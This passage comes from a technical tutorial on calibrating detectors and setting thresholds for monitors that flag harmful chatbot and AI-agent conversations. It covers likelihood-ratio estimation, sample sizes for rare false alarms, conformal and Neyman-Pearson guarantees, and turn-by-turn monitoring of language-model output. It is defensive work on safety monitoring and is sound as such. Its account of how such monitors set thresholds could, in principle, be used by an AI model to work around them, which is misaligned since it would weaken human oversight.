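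The choice of scale has a smaller effect. Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than ratings from 0 to 100, and ratings from 0 to 5 did worst. Changing the scale or the wording of the prompt also invalidates the old conversion. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, alternative prompts hardly affected how two judges ranked solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9, but changed the scale of the scores. A developer who checked only the AUROC after editing a prompt would see almost no difference, even though the same rating might now have a different LLR.

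## How much data an extreme likelihood ratio needs

The precision of a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) estimated from counts depends mainly on the smaller of the two counts. The judge in the last example gave its top rating to 500 of 1,000 harmful conversations and 20 of 10,000 harmless ones, for a likelihood ratio of 250. A count of k independent cases varies by about √k from sample to sample, so the standard error of the LLR is about √(1/500 + 1/20) = 0.23. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 160 to 390, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 harmless conversations. If the developer had used only 1,000 harmless conversations, about 2 would have received the top rating, and the interval would run from about 60 to 1,000.

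Few harmless conversations can score above a high threshold, however good the detector is. By the universal bound, at most one in 1,000 can have a calibrated LLR above 6.9, and in the running example only about 7 in 100,000 do. Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* that a large LLR arises only in the tail of at least one of the two distributions. Samples contain few cases from the tails, so adding or removing a handful can greatly change the estimated density. For a rare-event monitor, the sparse tail is in the non-target distribution. In the running example, about 21% of harmful conversations score above the same threshold.

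### The Rule of 30 and the rule of three

Speaker-recognition researcher George Doddington proposed the Rule of 30, under which a tester who observes at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. The relative standard error of a count of 30 is 1/√30, or about 18%, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, or about 30%.

The false-alarm rate at the running example's stricter threshold of 6.9 is 0.0072%, so about 420,000 harmless cases are needed to produce 30 false alarms. At the threshold of 2.3, where the rate is 1.2%, about 2,600 are enough. Greater precision requires many more errors. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, calculates that estimating an error rate to within 10% requires 276 errors, and to within 1% requires 27,100. Few operators need that much precision, because an error of 30%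 in a likelihood ratio shifts the LLR by only about 0.3, and in the running example even a twofold mistake in the cost ratio raised the total cost by less than 10%.

Brümmer and de Villiers apply the rule to both misses and false alarms, at every threshold of interest, in both the calibration set and the test set. At the stricter threshold, a developer who follows them needs 420,000 harmless cases for calibration and a separate 420,000 for testing. The detector misses 79% of harmful conversations at that threshold, so 38 harmful cases give 30 misses. Measuring the detection rate to the same relative precision takes about 140 harmful cases.

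If a test produces no false alarms at all, the rule of three still gives an upper limit. When the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.03%, which is still four times the rate in the running example. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. (Both figures assume that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. Choosing it on the same cases requires a different calculation.)

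Under the Rule of 3, a tester needs at least 3,000 cases, with no false alarms among them, to show that a false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% takes 30,000 cases under the Rule of 30. Iyer also warns against reading the Rule of 30 as an instruction to keep testing until the thirtieth error, because the tester then wouldn't know in advance how large the test has to be.

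Both rules require independent cases. If one customer's software sends a chatbot the same harmless request 1,000 times, all the copies get roughly the same score, so 30 false alarms from that customer provide little more evidence than one. A developer should therefore count customers or distinct kinds of request as well as conversations.

### The trial shortage of 2010

In 2010, NIST changed the operating point of its speaker-recognition evaluation, which raised the Bayes threshold from 2.3 to 6.9. The existing collections of recordings then produced too few false alarms, so Brümmer and de Villiers made many more non-target trials from the recordings they had. Their development list grew to about eight million trials. Each trial compares two recordings, so the number of possible non-target trials grows with the square of the number of speakers. For example, with two recordings from each of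 1,000 speakers, comparing every first recording with every second one gives 1,000 target trials and 999,000 non-target trials.

These trials are not independent, since each recording appears in many of them. Iyer points out that the Rule of 30 then has no mathematical justification. Brümmer and de Villiers raise the same doubt in a footnote, but report that the rule worked well in practice. In their simulation, a deliberately miscalibrated set of LLRs appeared to do better than the true ones at thresholds where fewer than 30 false alarms remained.

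A company that monitors a chatbot can't multiply its data by pairing conversations, but it has plenty of traffic and doesn't have to label all of it. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 420,000 contains about 4 harmful ones, and only about 1 of these scores above the stricter threshold. Treating the whole sample as harmless therefore overstates the false-alarm rate by about 3%, and reviewers can remove that error by reading the 31 or so conversations above the threshold. At a threshold of 11.5, reviewers have to read the conversations above it, because two thirds of them are harmful and the uncorrected rate would be three times too high.

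### Beyond the last data point

The pool adjacent violators algorithm (PAV) gives infinite LLRs at the ends of the scale. Only targets score above the highest-scoring non-target, so the proportion of targets in the top block is 1 and its odds are infinite. This happened to a single score in the ten-case example, but it also happens with large samples. Whatever the score distribution, an average of 1/(N + 1) of new non-targets score higher than all N non-targets in the calibration set. With 10,000 harmless conversations in the calibration set, about 1,000 out of ten million new ones would score above them all. PAV would give nearly all of these an infinite LLR, which outweighs any base rate. A company that followed the rule for choosing among several actions would then report about 1,000 innocent users to the authorities.

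Parametric fits give a finite LLR at every score, but far from the data that LLR comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose again that 1% of harmless conversations are crime fiction with scores centred on 2. A developer who fits one bell curve to all the harmless conversations would get a likelihood ratio of more than 20,000 at a score of 5, where the true value is 1,200. A sample of 10,000 harmless conversations would contain, on average, only 0.14 with scores above 5, so the developer would probably not notice the error.

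Morrison and Poh describe a court case in which the voice on a phone recording belonged to one of two sisters. The analysts had five recordings of each sister. When they left one of the elder sister's recordings out of the fit and tested it, bell curves with a shared variance gave it a likelihood ratio of 3 × 10^40, which is more than any sample of ten recordings can justify.

Smoothing the observed scores instead of assuming a bell curve doesn't solve the problem. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* (Guo, Li and Tang, 2026) smooths the scores of a detector of manipulated faces. Real images clustered near a score of 0.4 and fakes near 0.6. In the gap between the clusters, where there were hardly any images, the smoothed curves produced likelihood ratios from a thousand to ten billion.

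### Pseudo-counts

The simplest remedy is to add invented cases that contradict the detector. For PAV, the developer adds one harmless case above the highest score and one harmful case below the lowest before running the algorithm. In the ten-case example, the harmful case at 3.6 then shares a block with the invented harmless one. The set now contains 5 harmful and 7 harmless cases, so the block's likelihood ratio is (1/5)/(1/7) = 1.4 instead of infinity.

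In a sample of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations from the running example, about 200 harmful ones score above all the harmless ones. With the invented non-target added, this block has a likelihood ratio of (200/1,001)/(1/10,001), or about 2,000, and an LLR of 7.6. This method cannot produce a likelihood ratio above N + 1, because every block that contains targets has at least one non-target in or above it.

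Morrison and Poh developed a version for logistic regression. At the score of every real case, they add two pseudo-cases, one labelled as a target and one as a non-target, with small weights that add up to a fixed total, equivalent to 5 real cases in their tests. The pseudo-cases are evidence that the score does not distinguish targets from non-targets, so they flatten the fitted line and pull every LLR towards zero. The effect shrinks as the number of real cases increases. For the sister's recording with a likelihood ratio of 3 × 10^40, this method gave 9.6.

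The flattening makes the LLRs less accurate on average. On comparisons of glass fragments, the pseudo-cases raised the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) from 0.021 to 0.104. Morrison and Poh conceded that a total of 5 may have been too high, and suggested 1 or 2, provided the analyst chooses the value before seeing the data.

They accept some loss of accuracy to avoid overstating the strength of evidence. An operator who is worried about misses has less reason to accept that loss. If flattening reduced the slope in the running example from 3 to 2.5 without moving the zero point, an operator with a Bayes threshold of 6.9 would flag scores above 4.26 instead of 3.80. The operator would then detect 10% of harmful conversations instead of 21%.

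### Capping the LLR at what the data support

In 2016 Vergeer and colleagues proposed the empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB), which leave moderate LLRs alone and cap extreme ones. The method asks how high a Bayes threshold could be before one more error made the system worse than useless. Morrison and Poh give the calculation, which for the upper bound has these steps:

1. Take a threshold t above zero. Count the targets with LLRs at or below t (misses) and the non-targets with LLRs above t (false alarms).
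2. Add one invented miss and one invented false alarm, and recalculate the miss rate (FNR) and the false-alarm rate (FPR).
3. Calculate FNR + e^t × FPR. For an operator whose Bayes threshold is t, this is the cost of using the system divided by the cost of never flagging anything.
4. Repeat for other thresholds. The upper bound is the highest t at which the result is still below 1.
5. Replace every LLR above the bound with the bound.

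The method sets the lower bound symmetrically, for negative LLRs. In the example of the two sisters, the system made no errors, so step 3 gives 1/6 + e^t × 1/6. This is below 1 as long as the likelihood ratio e^t is below 5, so the method reduces the likelihood ratio from 3 × 10^40 to 5. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module implements the method in open code and, by default, adds one misleading LLR to each class, as in step 2.

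For the running example, with 1,000 harmful conversations and error counts at their expected values, the upper bound is 5.6 with 1,000 harmless conversations, 7.1 with 10,000, 8.6 with 100,000 and 9.9 with a million. Each tenfold increase in harmless conversations raises the bound by about 1.5. An operator with a Bayes threshold of 6.9 and 1,000 harmless conversations would never flag anything, because no LLR could exceed 5.6. The operator would need more data before relying on such a threshold, but the detector may still be useful there.

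According to Klomp (2024), in *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems*, analysts often cap likelihood ratios at the number of non-targets in the data and set a lower limit of one divided by the number of targets. This rule agrees with the full calculation when the system separates the classes perfectly, as with the sisters, but otherwise it allows values that are too extreme. In the running example, with 10,000 harmless conversations, it would allow an LLR of 9.2 instead of 7.1. Guo and colleagues had 6,367 real images from 199 videos to calibrate on, but the full method capped their likelihood ratios at about 98, an LLR of 4.6.

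Morrison and Poh object to the "cliff-edge" at the bound, where the LLR suddenly stops rising. In Guo and colleagues' data, 36% of the images lay beyond one of the two bounds, so the capped values no longer ranked them. A monitoring team can avoid this loss by using the raw score to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

### Tail models from extreme value theory

A cap discards whatever the shape of the tail could reveal. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate that doesn't depend on the shape of the whole distribution. By a theorem from the 1970s, the part of almost any smooth distribution that lies above a high enough level u follows approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

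P(score > u + y | score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far scores typically exceed u, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, very high scores are more common than under the exponential, and if ξ is negative, scores have a maximum.

In the running example, a developer with 10,000 harmless conversations could set u at 2.33, which leaves the top 100 conversations above it. Matching the mean and variance of the true tail gives a σ of 0.37 and a ξ of −0.10. At a score of 3.80, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0066%, close to the true 0.0072%, even though a sample of this size contains on average less than one conversation above that score.

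A real fit would be much less certain. With 100 cases in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09. If the mean excess over u stays the same and ξ moves by two standard errors either way, the estimated false-alarm rate varies nearly a thousandfold, from 0.00002% to 0.018%. A negative ξ also brings back the infinite LLRs, because the fitted tail ends at a score of about 6.1. Setting ξ to zero avoids both problems and gives a rate of 0.013%, which is nearly twice the true value but errs towards expecting too many false alarms.

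The theory assumes that cases are independent and come from a single stable distribution, that u is high enough for the approximation to hold, and that no new kind of case appears at scores beyond those in the data. The last assumption is the weakest in monitoring. Suppose one harmless conversation in 50,000 comes from toxicology students and scores around 5. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such conversations, yet they would cause about 97% of the false alarms at a threshold of 5. Only a larger sample or a deliberate search for such groups would reveal them.

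### When targets are scarce

Developers usually have far fewer targets than non-targets, so they collect the two separately. Political scientists who study wars do the same. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a data set of 303,814 entries, one per pair of countries per year, of which only 1,042 record a war. They recommend keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful entries, which can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

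Sampling targets and non-targets separately changes how many cases each class has, but not how the scores are distributed within it, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. In logistic regression, only the offset needs correcting. King and Zeng subtract the log-odds of a target in the sample, which removes the training base rate, and then add the log-odds in the population. A developer who wants only the LLR can stop after the subtraction and doesn't need to know the population base rate.

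King and Zeng advise against collecting more than about two to five non-targets per target when non-targets cost money, because the uncertainty of a fit depends roughly on √(1/T + 1/N) for T targets and N non-targets. With 100 targets, this value falls only from 0.110 to 0.100 when the number of non-targets rises from 500 to a million. The advice is sound for fitting a straight line, but checking the far tail still requires 420,000 harmless cases under the Rule of 30. A developer can fit the line on a small sample and then check the tail on a large one.

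Both samples must also come from the same population. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country, because the two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care. A company makes this mistake if it takes its harmful conversations from user complaints and its harmless ones from all traffic. The resulting LLR would partly measure how likely users are to complain.

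### Bias from small numbers of targets

Logistic regression has a further weakness with few targets: on average, it underestimates the probability of the rare event. King and Zeng explain this with the lowest-scoring targets. Many non-targets show clearly how far their distribution extends upwards, but the lowest score among a handful of targets is nearly always higher than the lowest score that targets can have. The fit therefore places the boundary between the classes too high. For a model with a known slope of 1, they approximate the bias of the offset as

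(π̄ − 0.5) / [n × π̄ × (1 − π̄)]

where n is the number of cases and π̄ the average probability of a target. When targets are rare, this is close to −1/(2T). With 5 targets the bias is about −0.1, and with 100 it is −0.005, far smaller than the random error of about 0.1. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, accordingly stresses that the number of events matters and not their rarity. Twenty events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 in 100,000 are not.

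Small samples also tend to make the slope too steep, which exaggerates high LLRs. King and Zeng estimate the bias of every coefficient with one additional weighted regression and subtract it, which also reduces the random error. They then average the predicted probability over the remaining uncertainty in the coefficients. If the log-odds have a standard error of 0.5, this averaging raises a small probability by about 12%.

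The University of Notre Dame's *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* cites later work in which the correction was somewhat too large in samples of fewer than 200 cases. It recommends David Firth's penalised likelihood method, which builds the correction into the fit. For a model with only an offset, this is equivalent to adding half a case to each class. The method also gives a finite slope when the scores separate the classes completely, whereas ordinary logistic regression gives an infinite one.

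With these corrections, about 100 targets can be enough for a straight-line conversion. In the running example, if the developer knows everything except the mean target score and estimates it from 100 targets, the standard error of the LLR is 0.08 at a score of 3.80 and 0.2 at a score of 5. This calculation assumes that the scores follow the assumed bell curves and that the 100 targets are typical of real ones.

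### Synthetic and red-team targets

A company without 100 real cases can have staff act as attackers (red-teaming) or have a language model write harmful conversations. These simulated cases reduce the random error but leave the real distribution of harmful scores unknown. If real attackers in the running example produced scores centred on 2 instead of 3, a score of 3.80 would have an LLR of 5.6 instead of 6.9, and the detection rate at that threshold would be 4% instead of 21%. The false-alarm rate would stay the same, because it depends only on harmless traffic. Guo and colleagues' detector shows how much a change of source can matter, with an AUROC of 0.983 on fakes from the collection it was trained on and between 0.621 and 0.783 on fakes from other collections.

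Synthetic targets also provide less evidence than their number suggests. A thousand rewordings of 20 attack plans are closer to 20 independent cases than to 1,000. The average detection rate depends on the mix of attacks, which is arbitrary because the developers decide how many examples of each kind to write.

Even a few real cases are therefore worth setting aside as a check. If the detector flags all of 10 real harmful conversations, its miss rate is at most 26% with 95% confidence, by the exact form of the rule of three. If it flags only 2 of the 10 but flagged 90% of the synthetic conversations, the synthetic ones were too easy.

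### Sample sizes

The table lists how many independent harmless cases a developer needs at different false-alarm rates. The second column gives the corresponding LLR threshold in the running example. The third gives the number of cases needed under the rule of three, assuming the test produces no false alarms. The last two give the number needed to measure the rate to within 30% and 10%, with 90% confidence.

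| False-alarm rate | LLR threshold, running example | To show the rate is no higher | To measure it within 30% | To measure it within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 300 | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.01% | 6.7 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.0072% | 6.9 | 42,000 | 420,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.001% | 8.3 | 300,000 | 3 million | 28 million |
| 0.0001% | 9.8 | 3 million | 30 million | 280 million |

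## Setting a threshold from harmless traffic with a guarantee

A developer who has few harmful cases, or whose harmful cases may not resemble future attacks, can cap the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold from harmless cases alone, without a log-likelihood ratio (LLR). The cap holds whatever the harmful cases look like, but to guarantee it, the developer has to calculate how far the true false-alarm rate could exceed the rate in the sample.

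The detector can also be trained without examples of the target. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, modelled the activations of six language models on safe text and flagged text with unusual activations. Their two methods had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe text. The rules for setting a threshold work with any score, good or bad, as long as the harmless sample was not used to train the detector.

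### Why the plain quantile overshoots

Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% and has 10,000 harmless cases. A threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores gives a rate of exactly 0.1% on those cases, but the true rate depends on which cases happened to be sampled. It exceeds 0.1% in 46% to 58% of samples, depending on where in that gap the threshold lies, and can easily be as low as 0.05% or as high as 0.17%.

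*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate for any detector. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n harmless scores, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is about 1/√k times the mean.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show the same problem with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, and for each chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

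The spread also appears in real tests. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% and repeated the calibration on 20 random splits into 200 and 800 cases. The measured rates ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 expected from sampling error alone.

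Using a better formula for the rate at each rank does not help much. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) calculates that with 50,000 harmless cases and a target of 0.1%, this changes the estimate by about 0.6%, while the sampling error is about 28% either way. The developer can reduce the sampling error with more data or allow for it with a higher threshold.

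### Choosing the threshold by rank

Tong and colleagues calculate how much higher the threshold has to be. Let α be the cap on the false-alarm rate, and let c be the unknown score that exactly a share α of harmless cases reach. A threshold breaks the cap only if it is below c. Suppose the developer places the threshold just above the (m + 1)-th highest of n harmless scores, so that m cases reach it. This threshold can be below c only if at most m of the n cases reach c. Each case does so with probability α, independently of the others, so

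P(true false-alarm rate > α) ≤ Σ (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to m

The developer chooses a tolerance δ, such as 5%, and takes the largest m for which the sum is at most δ. No assumption about the shape of the distribution is necessary. If m is 0, the sum is (1 − α)^n, so the smallest usable sample is

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

A cap of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 harmless cases, about what the rule of three gives. With fewer cases, even a threshold above every score in the sample cannot guarantee the cap at that confidence. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers parametric thresholds, which can work with smaller samples but depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

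The table applies the rule to the running example, in which harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 3. If the developer knew the harmless distribution exactly, a 0.1% cap on the false-positive rate would allow a detection rate of 46%.

| Harmless cases | Cases that may reach the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Detection rate at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 34% |
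| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% | 46% |

With the smallest sample, the guarantee reduces detections by about a quarter. Most of this loss disappears at 100,000 cases, a small number for a company with millions of conversations a day.

The calculation requires independent cases from the same distribution as future harmless traffic, and Tong and colleagues name this requirement as the method's main limitation. The guarantee still holds when scores are tied if the threshold lies strictly above the tied value.

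### Guarantees on average and with high probability

A weaker guarantee needs less data. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed, promises only that the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. For false alarms, the rule is to take the largest m that satisfies

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

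The proof here is short. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 cases, old and new. It can reach the threshold only if it ranks among the top m + 1, which happens with probability (m + 1)/(n + 1).

For a cap of 0.1%, this rule needs at least 999 harmless cases. With exactly 999, the threshold lies just above the highest score among them, and the false-alarm rate averages 0.1% across samples. But the rate exceeds 0.1% in 37% of samples and 0.3% in 5% of them. With 10,000 cases, the rule gives m = 9 and the rate exceeds the cap in 46% of samples, so the rule is hardly more cautious than the plain quantile.

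Whether an average is good enough depends on how often the developer calibrates. If a developer sets new thresholds every week for dozens of detectors, its total false alarms will be close to the promised average. But a single threshold kept for a year depends on one calibration sample, and an unlucky sample will affect every conversation that year.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) offer the stronger guarantee in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold, then picks the lowest threshold where the bound is below the cap both there and at all higher thresholds. The true rate is then within the cap with probability at least 1 − δ. When each case either sets off a false alarm or does not, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which gives the same threshold as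 Tong and colleagues' rule. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces this kind of guarantee to the tolerance regions that statisticians studied in the 1940s.

The newer methods also work for graded losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues limit the average share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a cap of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A chatbot company could similarly limit the average share of a harmless user's requests that it interrupts.

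Conformal risk control requires that the loss never increases when the threshold moves in the cautious direction. The share of flags that are wrong can break this condition, because raising the threshold can remove more correct flags than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, so a developer cannot use the same formula to guarantee precision.

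### Bounds that hold at every threshold

The rules so far apply to one threshold and a cap fixed in advance. An operator with separate thresholds for logging, review and blocking can divide δ among them. With three thresholds, the smallest usable sample for a cap of 0.1% rises from 2,995 to about 4,100. But an operator who wants to look at the whole curve before choosing needs a bound that covers every threshold at once.

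The best-known bound of this kind is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate differs from the measured one, at every threshold, by at most

√[log(2/δ) / (2n)]

Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for a threshold set on harmless data alone, with a margin for the difference between the measured and true false-positive rates. The margin is acceptable for common events, but it is as large in the tail of the distribution as in the middle, even though measured rates vary most in the middle. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 7.4 million harmless cases. With fewer than about 1.8 million, the margin exceeds 0.1 percentage points, so no threshold can be guaranteed to meet a 0.1% cap on the false-positive rate.

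By contrast, Tong and colleagues' rule needs only 12,000 cases to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% when the measured rate is 0.05%. Bates, Candès and colleagues show that a bound covering every threshold can keep most of this advantage if it uses an inequality that is tight for the most extreme scores and loose elsewhere. With 1,000 harmless cases and 90% confidence, their bound limits the false-alarm rate at the highest score in the sample to 0.46%, compared with about 4% for the DKW formula and 0.23% for a bound that covers only that threshold.

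### Monitoring a conversation while it unfolds

A monitor that scores a conversation after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 4.9% of harmless 50-turn conversations would trigger at least one. Treating the whole conversation as one case and calibrating on its highest score fixes this. *PrefixGuard* (2026) does this for AI agents, using the highest score from each successful run, and its guarantee holds on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses the highest scores in groups of related harmless cases to set thresholds with 95% confidence for probes on agents.

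In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple monitor that raises an alarm the first time the score passes a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound. They compared this monitor with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test that estimates at each step how much more probable the scores so far are for a failing text than for a sound one. All the monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

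One experiment was on wrong answers to math problems from the MATH data set. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, and a separate model scored each step of their solutions. The other experiments were on harmful output. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored conversations in which Anthropic's red team tried to provoke a model. A small model trained on FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, scored the text of those exchanges token by token.

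The fixed thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limits on all the data. The only violation came from one version of e-valuator, which is meant to control false alarms at every step but exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes correct likelihood ratios, which e-valuator has to estimate, while a threshold on raw scores doesn't need them.

Detection rates did not clearly favour either approach. On MATH, the threshold from the confidence bound detected about as many wrong solutions as the other version of e-valuator, and the one from conformal risk control detected more, as its weaker guarantee would suggest. The fixed thresholds did best on FineHarm, with detection rates close to 100%, and e-valuator did best on the red-team conversations, where detection stayed below 80%. The quality of the scores affected detection more than the choice of approach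 did. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step-scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, detection at a cap of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

The fixed thresholds also raised alarms earlier. On MATH, they did so after about half of the solution. Part of this difference may be due to the measure, which averages only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches failures visible only near the end will look slower.

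These results provide little evidence about detecting very rare harms. The comparison of the two kinds of score used caps from 5% to 50%, and even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce half a million false alarms in ten million harmless conversations. The calculation behind the guarantee is equally valid at a 0.1% cap, but the detection rates and delays could be very different.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

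The same rules can limit misses if the developer applies them to targets. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on unsafe texts, count those that never set off an alarm, and choose the least sensitive threshold that keeps the miss rate within a chosen cap. This worked on MATH for both kinds of guarantee. They know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that offers such a guarantee.

A guarantee on misses requires relatively few targets, because the cap on misses is usually much looser than the cap on false alarms. To promise a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 29 targets, and with 100 targets can miss up to 4. Tong and colleagues apply their method to a forecasting data set with 60 onsets of mass killing by a state among 6,365 observations. For these data, they consider it reasonable to cap the miss rate at 20% with 90% confidence if forecasters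 can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

In the running example, a miss rate of 10% requires a threshold of 1.72, where the false-alarm rate is 4.3%, or 430,000 conversations in ten million. No single threshold gives this detector both a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by using two thresholds and leaving the cases between them undecided, so that both error rates stay within their caps among the cases it decides. If the operator flagged scores above 3.09 and cleared those below 1.72, about 4% of harmless and 44% of harmful conversations would fall between the thresholds and need further review.

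### False-alarm calibration compared with LLR calibration

Berlin, at Cisco, extends the approach from one threshold to the whole scale of scores. His method converts each raw score into a number that corresponds to a false-alarm rate. A converted score of 0.30 always means that 1% of harmless cases score at least that high, 0.50 means 0.1%, and 0.70 means 0.01%. The company repeats the conversion for every new version of a detector. Cisco gives the example of a customer who blocks one harmless request in 1,000 and doesn't want an update to raise that to one in 200 without notice.

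He tested the conversion on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. He fitted it to 59,706 legitimate payments and measured the false-alarm rate on another 139,315. At a target of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%, and the detector caught 83% of the fraud. At a target of 0.01%, the measured rate was 0.0093%, but this was based on only 13 false alarms, so the 95% interval ran from 0.005% to 0.016%. These rates are estimates, not guaranteed upper limits.

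Berlin argues that in security, harmless traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, while attackers change their methods as soon as detectors improve. A calibrated probability and an LLR both depend on what past attacks looked like, but the false-alarm rate does not.

The drawback of this independence is that the converted score does not measure evidence. The table shows three detectors like the one in the running example. They differ in the distance between their average scores for harmless and harmful conversations. All three have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at the threshold, and one conversation in 100,000 is harmful.

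| Distance between the averages | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 118 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 14% | 65 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 2% | 13 | 0.02% |

Each of the three detectors would give a conversation exactly at the threshold a converted score of 0.50, although that score is nine times as strong evidence of harm from the best detector as from the worst. An operator who sees only harmless traffic can't tell which detector is running. Chen and colleagues likewise note that controlling false alarms does not bound the miss rate.

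Harmless data alone can be used to limit the share of wrong flags, but only in batches. Bates, Candès and colleagues give each new case the smallest false-alarm rate at which it would be flagged, estimated from the harmless sample. They then find the largest r for which r cases in a batch of M have a rate of at most r × q/M, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms among the flags. Flagging those r cases keeps the expected share at or below q. In the running example, with a q of 50% and ten million conversations, the method would avoid low precision mostly by flagging almost nothing. It would catch only about 2 of the 100 harmful conversations and would need over five million harmless cases for calibration.

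When costs change, only the Bayes threshold changes if the LLRs are calibrated, but with a capped false-alarm rate, somebody has to choose a new cap and then reset the threshold or look it up on Berlin's scale. Finding the best cap for the new costs requires the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which can't be estimated without targets.

### Using both together

A developer with some targets does not have to choose. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the review team can read about 10,000 of ten million conversations. After fitting the LLRs, the developer still has 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations in reserve.

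1. The costs and base rate give a Bayes threshold of 4.61. About 120 of the reserved harmless conversations reach it, so with 95% confidence the false-alarm rate is at most 0.14%. This could mean 14,000 false alarms, more than the team can read.
2. The team's capacity amounts to a cap of about 0.1%. By Tong and colleagues' rule, 83 of the harmless conversations may reach the threshold, which puts it at an LLR of about 4.9.
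3. The developer uses the higher of the two thresholds. At an LLR of 4.9, the implied cost of a miss is about 730 false alarms instead of 1,000. A difference this small adds little to the total cost, so hiring more reviewers is not urgent.
4. About 44 of the 100 harmful conversations reach the threshold, so with 95% confidence the detection rate is at least 36%. Together with the cap on false alarms, this gives a flag a likelihood ratio of at least 360 and a precision of at least 0.36%, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

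Using the LLRs, the developer can compare the threshold with the error costs and see what is lost because capacity is limited. If the fitted conversion from scores to LLRs is wrong, that comparison will be wrong too, but the cap on false alarms still holds because it depends only on the count of harmless cases. The detection and precision figures are less certain because they also require the 100 reserved harmful conversations to resemble those the monitor will process.

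## Testing whether calibrated scores lead to good decisions

A developer can test log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) by using them to make decisions on labelled cases that were not used in training or calibration. The developer flags every case whose LLR is at or above the Bayes threshold η, counts the errors and calculates their cost.

### Actual and minimum cost

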